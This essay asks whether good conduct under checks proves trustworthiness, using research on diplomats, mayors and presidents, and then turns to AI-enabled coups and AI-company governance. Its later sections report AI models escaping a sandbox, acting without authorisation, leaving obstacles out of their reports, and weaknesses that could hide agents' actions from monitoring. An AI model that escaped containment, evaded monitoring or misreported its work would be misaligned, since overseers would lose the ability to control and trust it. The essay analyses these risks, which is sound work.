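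Parking offences are trivial compared with what happened in the Congo, but they allow a much cleaner comparison. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied United Nations officials whose diplomatic immunity meant that New York City couldn't make them pay parking fines. The police still ticketed their cars, which left a record of what about 1,700 officials from 149 countries did when the city couldn't enforce the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was parking in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance.

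In October 2002, the State Department allowed New York City to take away the diplomatic plates of any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. The average diplomat's unpaid violations fell by about 98%, from 0.90 a month to 0.02. Diplomats had also collected fewer tickets after the attacks of September 2001, but the later drop was much sharper and coincided with the new rule.

Before the rule changed, diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to leave more tickets unpaid. In Fisman and Miguel's main analysis, diplomats from a country as honest as Norway had about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria. The threat of losing a car's plates cut unpaid tickets by about 98%, so enforcement made a bigger difference than this very large gap in corruption. The link with corruption was also weak in the raw figures, with a correlation of only 0.18. Kuwait had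 the worst record, with 249 unpaid tickets a year for each diplomat, although experts didn't rate it as especially corrupt.

The speed of the change fits disclosure, or a simple response to temptation, better than the idea that power transforms people. If years of immunity had altered these officials' characters so deeply that they no longer cared about rules, a threat to their number plates wouldn't have made them care again within a month. It seems more likely that many of them had always been willing to park illegally if they faced no penalty.

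### Mayors and village roads

Politicians who steal public money do more damage than diplomats who park illegally, and term limits allow a similar study of them. A Brazilian mayor can serve only two terms in a row. Voters can punish a first-term mayor by refusing to re-elect him, but they have much less power over a second-term mayor, because few have much of a political future to protect. Only 12% of the second-term mayors who served from 2001 to 2004 were elected again in 2008.

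Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used reports from a national programme that picked towns by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. In Itapetinga, for example, officials invited bids for school lunches only an hour before each deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother. Across 476 towns, the auditors linked 5.5% of the money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors.

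The lottery decided which towns were audited but not which mayors were in their second term, so second-term mayors might have been more corrupt because they had more practice at stealing or were cleverer politicians. Ferraz and Finan found that first-term mayors who had practice from an earlier term were still less corrupt than second-term mayors. So were first-term mayors who went on to win re-election and were presumably just as clever. They also compared towns where the incumbent had barely won re-election with towns where he had barely lost, and found gaps in corruption of about three to five percentage points, although there were too few towns to estimate the gap precisely.

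Voters were unlikely to notice or care about some violations, such as spending health money on teachers' salaries. First-term mayors committed about as many of these as second-term mayors. We would expect this if the prospect of an election made mayors more careful about what voters could see, without making them more honest. The result gives less reason to hope that years of good conduct under checks will turn into good character.

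In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly varied the chance of a government audit across 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were each about to build a road. Some villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly examine their project, while the rest faced the usual chance of about 4%. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of each one to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and investigators asked about local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that and the village's reported spending as missing money. The team had also built several test roads honestly, to allow for the materials that any builder loses.

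In villages that didn't expect an audit, about 28% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. The reduction was similar whether the auditors came both during and after construction or only afterwards, so the officials seem to have responded to the threat of an audit rather than to the auditors' corrections.

Almost 20% of the money was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit. One reason is that the auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually missing paperwork or procedural failures, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Officials also seem to have found other ways to benefit. Auditors didn't check who worked on the road, and in villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it.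 Olken notes that the relatives might have been reliable workers, but he thinks nepotism is a somewhat better explanation.

Inviting ordinary villagers to oversee the project did much less good. Hundreds of invitations increased attendance at village meetings by about 40%, but had no clear effect on the total amount missing. Villagers did reduce cheating on wages, where some of them stood to lose their own pay, but they had less reason to challenge the loss of materials such as gravel.

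### What happens when every check disappears

The effects of the three checks were very different in size:

| Officials | Measure | Without the check, or with a weak one | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats in New York | Unpaid tickets a month | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mayors in Brazil | Share of audited money linked to corruption | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Officials in Javanese villages | Share of road money missing | 28% | About 20% |

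Small effects like those in Brazil and Java may mean only that the check was weak. They do not show that Brazilian mayors had less desire to steal than diplomats had to park illegally. New York could easily see which cars had unpaid tickets and take away their plates, while a Brazilian voter might never hear about a rigged contract.

These studies also measure what happens when one check changes while others remain. A second-term mayor still had to worry about prosecutors, journalists and federal auditors. Ferraz and Finan found that whether a mayor could stand again made little difference to corruption in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, mayors who could stand again were less corrupt by nine percentage points. This suggests that one check can largely substitute for another.

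When several checks guard against the same abuse, removing one could give a very misleading idea of what would happen without any. Suppose two independent checks each stop 90% of attempted abuses. With both in place, one attempt in 100 succeeds. Without one of them, ten succeed, which may seem tolerable. Without either, all 100 succeed. Removing the second check therefore adds ten times as many successful abuses as removing the first. Jones and Olken's finding that individual autocrats mattered most where they faced the fewest restraints is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that they behaved worse.

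### Presidents at the end of their terms

A president can sometimes remove a check on himself, such as a term limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their final permitted term tried to stay in power. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did.

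None of the presidents who tried to stay beyond their term limits simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds tried to amend it, as Paul Kagame did successfully in Rwanda. Others persuaded judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed an election, or adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted. Vladimir Putin let Dmitry Medvedev serve as president and kept control himself. This strategy depends on choosing a successor who will stay obedient after taking office, and it failed for two-thirds of the presidents who tried it.

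About a third of all incumbents who tried to stay in office failed, usually because of widespread public resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament building. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped a president from staying, while courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts. If the same failure rate applies outside the strongest democracies, about a third of the presidents there who reach the end of their terms stay in office.

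These figures make it hard to argue that only a rare type of politician clings to power. But they don't show that half of all people would, because every president in the sample had already sought and won high office. A president may also want to stay for reasons other than greed, such as fear of prosecution or a sincere belief that his successor would ruin the country.

We shouldn't give the presidents who left on time too much credit either. Some probably believed in the term limit, but others may have judged from the opposition, the army and the opinion polls that an attempt to stay would fail. Nobody can tell from the outside which of them would have left if staying had been easy.

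### How little a clean record proves

The same problem affects any attempt to judge someone by how he behaved under checks. Suppose that trustworthy people behave well under checks 99% of the time and untrustworthy people do so 90% of the time, because they don't want to be caught. We begin by thinking that a candidate is equally likely to be either. If we then see him behave well once, the probability that he is trustworthy becomes

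0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%.

Seeing someone behave well under institutional checks teaches us almost nothing about whether he is trustworthy. But suppose that without checks, trustworthy people behave well 90% of the time and untrustworthy people 30%. Seeing him behave well once without checks would then raise the probability that he is trustworthy from 50% to 75%.

Ferraz and Finan use a model of elections that shows why this happens. In a simplified form, honest politicians make up a share *π* of the candidates and always serve the voters in their first term. A corrupt politician does the same with probability *λ*, because he hopes to be re-elected and steal later. After a good first term, the probability that a politician is honest is

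*π* / (*π* + (1 − *π*)*λ*).

If half the candidates are honest and 30% of corrupt politicians behave well in their first term, a good first term raises the probability that a politician is honest from 50% to 77%. If 90% of corrupt politicians behave well, the probability rises only to 53%, and if all of them do, it stays at 50%. The more corrupt politicians a check restrains, the less we can learn from good behaviour about who is honest. People in a country with excellent institutions may therefore have very little idea which leaders they could trust without those institutions.

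A long record of good conduct under checks can still be weak evidence of trustworthiness, because self-control doesn't make each observation independent of the others. If an untrustworthy person had a separate one in ten chance of slipping each time, then with the figures of 99% and 90%, twelve good observations under checks would together be slightly stronger evidence than a single one without them. Suppose instead that nine out of ten untrustworthy people can behave well for as long as anyone is watching, that the tenth soon slips, and that trustworthy people never do. The probability that someone with a spotless record is trustworthy will then never rise above 53%, even after forty years.

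Bad behaviour under checks is much more informative than good behaviour. If a trustworthy person misbehaves 1% of the time and an untrustworthy one 10%, a single lapse raises the probability that the candidate is untrustworthy from 50% to 91%. Checks are fairly good at exposing people who can't restrain themselves even when restraint is in their interest, but poor at identifying patient people who are waiting for the check to disappear. These patient people may be the most dangerous to trust with secure power.

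Suppose a diplomat in the parking records is equally likely to be from Kuwait or Norway, and we learn that he left no tickets unpaid for a year. After enforcement began, Kuwaiti diplomats averaged 0.15 unpaid tickets a year and Norwegians none. If those tickets were spread randomly and evenly among the Kuwaitis, about 86% of them would have had a clean year, so the probability that our diplomat is Norwegian rises only from 50% to 54%. In the years before enforcement, Kuwaitis averaged 249 unpaid tickets a year, so a clean year would have made us almost certain that he was Norwegian.

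### Diplomats who behaved well anyway

The years before enforcement show who behaved well without it. In 22 of the 149 countries, the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat rounded to zero. The two free parking spaces that every country received may have been enough for some tiny delegations, but they can't explain the records of Japan, which had 47 diplomats, or Britain, which had 31. Turkish and Omani diplomats got many tickets but paid them, although nobody could force them to.

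This is evidence against the view that people obey rules only from fear of punishment. The simplest economic theory of crime predicts that diplomats from every country would have parked wherever they liked.

The good behaviour may still have depended on checks that city officials couldn't see. An ambassador might have ordered his staff to pay, or a foreign ministry might have punished diplomats who embarrassed it. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of such checks. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the general problem or the 2002 crackdown. Diplomats who broke the rules soon after arriving didn't leave New York any earlier than others, and a former city official said that missions had rarely if ever punished anyone for parking tickets. Ambassadors may still have privately told their staff to pay, but this evidence makes it more likely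 that many diplomats either thought it wrong to leave fines unpaid or would have been ashamed to do so in front of their colleagues.

Their restraint may also have weakened with time. The longer diplomats stayed in New York before enforcement began, the more tickets they tended to leave unpaid. The proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a very low level and still committed few violations. Perhaps they gradually learned that they wouldn't be punished. That difference in growth between countries is weak evidence, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each diplomat only with himself. Still, the general increase is a reason to doubt that someone who behaves well at first without checks will continue to.

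The temptation was also very small. A typical ticket was $55, and a diplomat who used a garage lost a little money and time. Many more of the student leaders behaved selfishly when they could gain a few extra dollars. A person who pays a parking fine that he could ignore shows some conscience, but we don't know how large a gain would lead him to act against it.

Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had also grown up in countries where most people follow such rules, worked every day with others from the same country, and would normally go home after a few years. Their good behaviour is evidence that habits formed under checks can survive for a while without them. A ruler with secure power might keep similar habits at first, but he would have to keep them for the rest of his life, among people with strong reasons to tell him that the rules no longer applied to him.

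## Whether past checks would hold if rulers needed fewer people

A president who wants to cancel an election needs people to close the polling stations, arrest the opposition and pay the police. Most checks on rulers work because these people can refuse. A supreme court has no army, so its order for a president to leave office matters only if soldiers and officials would stop obeying a president who ignored it. Taxpayers and workers can refuse too, by hiding income, striking or moving abroad. If machines could do all these people's work, many of the checks that restrained past rulers might stop working, even if the laws stayed the same.

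### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics much more power. They confined him to his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country. It sent thousands of troops and hundreds of armoured vehicles into Moscow.

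Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, went to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building. An army major turned his few tanks around to defend it, and journalists at the state broadcaster got footage of Yeltsin into the evening news. The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite unit, said they wouldn't take part, and several generals argued against it. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

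The plotters' indecision also helped to defeat them. Alpha surrounded Yeltsin's country house on the first morning, but nobody gave the order to arrest him. Participants still disagree about whether anyone gave a final order to storm the parliament, and after the coup failed, every officer had a reason to say he had refused.

The refusals weren't necessarily a matter of conscience. In January 1991, Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, where 14 civilians died, and Gorbachev then denied having ordered the attack. Officers who had taken the blame once may simply not have wanted to take it again. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. Suppose a soldier thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*, that he will suffer a penalty *R* for refusing if it does, and that he will suffer a penalty *O* for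 obeying if it doesn't. Refusing is safer for him if

*q* × *R* < (1 − *q*) × *O*.

If the penalty for refusing to join a coup that succeeds equals the penalty for joining one that fails, a soldier should refuse as soon as he thinks the coup will probably fail. Every refusal he hears about lowers his estimate of the coup's chances, so a few tanks changing sides could matter far more through their effect on other soldiers' expectations than through their firepower.

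The same reasoning can make refusal a weak check. If a coup looks certain to succeed, even soldiers who hate it will stand aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. A ruler may also be able to replace those who refuse. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. His superiors replaced and imprisoned him, and his army went in anyway.

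### How machines could replace the people who refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that very capable AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and running a government, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Nobody had such systems when they wrote. They worry that leaders could make AI workers loyal to themselves personally, openly or in secret, and that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves.

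The number of people a ruler needs matters because each of them might refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order then has a 12% chance of being carried out. If it needs only two officers, the chance is 81%, and if it needs none, the only obstacle is the ruler's own conscience. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and the 12% figure could be much higher or lower.

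A ruler would also need fewer people after taking power. An ordinary dictator has to keep rewarding the generals who put him in power, which gives them some influence over him. Davidson and colleagues think that a ruler with enough loyal machines could discard his human allies too. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, he would have almost no supporters left to satisfy.

The report's argument is about the opportunity to seize power in this way, and it seems strong if the machines become good enough and somebody deploys them widely. Both conditions are uncertain, but militaries and companies that fear falling behind their rivals would have a reason to deploy them. The report makes no claim about how many people would want to seize power this way, though Davidson argues elsewhere that those who did would probably be worse than average.

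In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone planning a coup. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work.

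About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall, and people's spending would have less influence on what companies produce. A government that got its taxes from AI companies instead of citizens would have little incentive to listen to those citizens. A company that kept its human staff out of kindness would tend to lose to one that replaced them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect each loss of human influence to make the next more likely, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence politics.

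### Evidence from oil states

Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they offer a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil wealth tends to help authoritarian governments survive. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for reliance on oil to make a country less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. That gives some hope to countries that already have strong institutions when AI begins to replace workers.

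Qatar is closer to the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because its rulers need little labour or money from its citizens. Foreigners do most of the work, and citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. Citizens still pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care, which fits Herd's view that a ruler who doesn't need his subjects is free to be generous. But citizens can plot and protest, and the ruling family may be paying them to stay content.

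Qatar needs its foreign workers' labour far more than its citizens', yet it has treated the foreign workers much worse. Until reforms between 2018 and 2020, most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. An employer could easily replace any one of them, and striking could get them deported. Being needed therefore protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them. Where workers already can't do that, AI would remove less protection than the argument suggests.

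### What might replace refusal

If several groups had equally capable AI, each could help stop the others from seizing power. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they expect access to narrow as development becomes more expensive and AI speeds up AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months as in three recent years. A lead of a few months could then become a very large advantage in capability. But leading American companies are now rarely more than a few months apart, so several might fully automate AI research at nearly the same time.

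Safety measures could narrow access too. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies because models had become harder to control. That might well be the safest way to handle a dangerous model, but it would also leave a very small group with abilities that nobody else had.

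Rivalry between groups with AI doesn't guarantee that any of them will look after everyone else. Medieval barons limited the power of kings for centuries without giving peasants much say.

Machines built to obey the law and refuse illegal orders could also replace human refusal. They could be better than soldiers in one respect, since they wouldn't fear for their families or wait to see who was winning. Davidson and colleagues recommend building in such refusals, testing for hidden loyalties and buying military systems from several suppliers, so that no one person could command enough of them to take power.

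But it is hard to specify which orders are illegal. In 1991, the Soviet vice-president claimed the presidency on the grounds that Gorbachev was too ill to serve, which would have been lawful if Gorbachev had been that ill. Yeltsin declared the emergency committee illegal and claimed command of the Soviet forces in Russia, though he arguably had no right to command them. A machine that followed the letter of the law might have sided with the plotters unless it could find out whether Gorbachev was too ill to serve.

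Copies of a machine would also tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 100 officers has an independent 5% chance of detecting a false justification, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does. If 100 robots run the same software, and that software has a 5% chance of detecting it, there is a 95% chance that none of them does. Shared software could also benefit the public, because if it detects the false justification, all 100 robots refuse. Using software from several independent developers would make it less likely that one error affected every machine.

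Most powerful people would lose if one of them took everything, which gives them a reason to support checks while nobody knows who would win. Suppose a leader values a share in power at *S* and sole power at *V*, and thinks he has a probability *p* of winning a struggle in which the losers get nothing. He should prefer checks if

*S* > *p* × *V*.

With ten equal rivals, a leader's chance of winning, *p*, is 10%, so he would prefer the struggle only if he valued sole power more than ten times as much as his share. If he comes to think his chance is 60%, he only has to value it 1.7 times as much. Leaders are therefore most likely to agree to checks early, before anyone pulls ahead. Even then they may fail to act together, as Stalin's rivals did.

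### Who controls an AI company

AI companies are a small test of whether people accept checks on power they expect to grow. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory, its founders negotiated over who would run a proposed for-profit company. That September, Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk, on his own behalf and Greg Brockman's, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, according to emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had said that he didn't want such control and that his initial control would soon be diluted. Sutskever answered that Musk might change his mind once the company made real progress, and reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever also asked Sam Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

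Sutskever and Brockman predicted that power might change a person's intentions, years before anyone had that power. Their prediction is unusually good evidence that people close to the technology took the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence about Musk's character, because they were also bargaining over their own positions. Musk ended the discussions and left the board a few months later.

OpenAI later created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit's board, which could dismiss its chief executive. In June 2023 Altman, by then chief executive, told an interviewer that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Within five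 days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Here the threat of refusal protected the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board could legally remove him, but the employees could empty the company by leaving. Many of them presumably trusted Altman more than the board, which had barely explained its decision. They were also waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have put that sale at risk. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

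If AI had been doing the employees' work, their threat to quit would have had little effect. The board might have won, or Altman might have kept control of the AI systems and ignored the board. Replacing workers removes one check and makes the outcome depend on who controls the AI, which could be a board as easily as a chief executive.

### Promises to stop

A company can also promise to restrain itself. In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it weakened that commitment, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its main stated reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that the tests for dangerous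 abilities were less clear than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

The main reason may well be correct. But any company in a close race could give it, so companies are likely to break promises that depend on it when those promises are hardest to keep. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy by itself, so the pledge was barely a check. Publishing the pledge still had some value because outsiders could see that Anthropic had abandoned it.

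OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence on the other side. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the second pause OpenAI had its own AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. They found several, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after making repairs.

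OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it sometimes acted without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's own assessment was that the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It is hard to tell how much the delay improved safety.

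Anthropic had stopped promising to delay training, but in November it put off the first stage of training its next model until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. If rivals are about three months apart, six weeks is half of a typical lead, so the delay could have weakened Anthropic's competitive position. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models and would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.

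Critics disagree about what the delay means. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or could confirm when training began. The essay announcing the delay came out 11 days after the company's shares started trading, and their price rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The same blogger believes the company did move something in its schedule, because it had already disclosed a delay to investors in a document where a false statement would carry legal risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that the company is moving in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

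We can learn fairly little from these decisions about how the same people would use great power. The companies stood to lose money and a few weeks or months of progress, and a reputation for safety also helps them attract staff and customers. More importantly, they paused because they might lose control of their models. Someone who wanted to rule the world with AI would also want to keep it in its sandbox until he was ready. A better test would be whether a company's leaders gave up some of their control over a model that worked perfectly.

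### Letting outsiders in

Some outsiders can now inspect AI companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They could inspect and report, which is more than outsiders could do in most companies, but they couldn't make OpenAI stop.

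On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure any problems are fixed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for the board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

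The accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said the firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Even when government audits were certain to happen, they stopped only part of the theft from Java's village roads. An auditor the company chooses and pays would probably have less effect, unless a bad report led customers, investors or Congress to act. Amodei wants Congress to make testing compulsory, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies.

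The accord is also mainly about models that do what nobody intended, such as breaking into other people's computers. None of its four layers covers whose orders a model should obey or how many people should have access to the most capable models. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's systems were working as intended even if the company intended them to obey its chief executive in everything.
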